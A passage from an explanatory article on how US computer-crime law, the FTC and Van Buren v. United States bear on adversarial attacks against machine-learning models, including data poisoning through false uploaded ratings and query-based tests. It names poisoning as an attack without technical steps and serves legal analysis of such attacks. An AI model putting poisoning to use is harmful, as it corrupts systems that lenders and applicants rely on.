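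Poisoning is just as hard to classify. An intruder who breaks into a company's storage to alter its training images has plainly accessed a computer without authorisation, regardless of how the images later affect the model. But the teenagers in the credit-scoring example used a website that invited their contributions. Calo and colleagues describe a case in which a court found a violation after a company kept using Facebook against its terms despite a formal warning. A contributor who kept uploading false ratings after such a warning would therefore be in a weaker position.

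In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed part of the law by holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they may enter. This makes it harder to build a case against an invited contributor under the access rules, but the decision did not concern the separate rule on causing damage.

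The act creates no liability for making a product with vulnerabilities, so a claim against a careless developer needs another basis. Calo and colleagues point to the Federal Trade Commission, which has pursued companies with poor data security for unfair or deceptive practices. They propose that regulators treat a failure to guard against adversarial attacks the same way, but the cases they describe involved exposed personal information.

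Investigators face some legal risk themselves. The act has no exception for research, and the tests that need only query access involve trying to fool someone else's system. An outside investigator should get the operator's written permission before running these tests.
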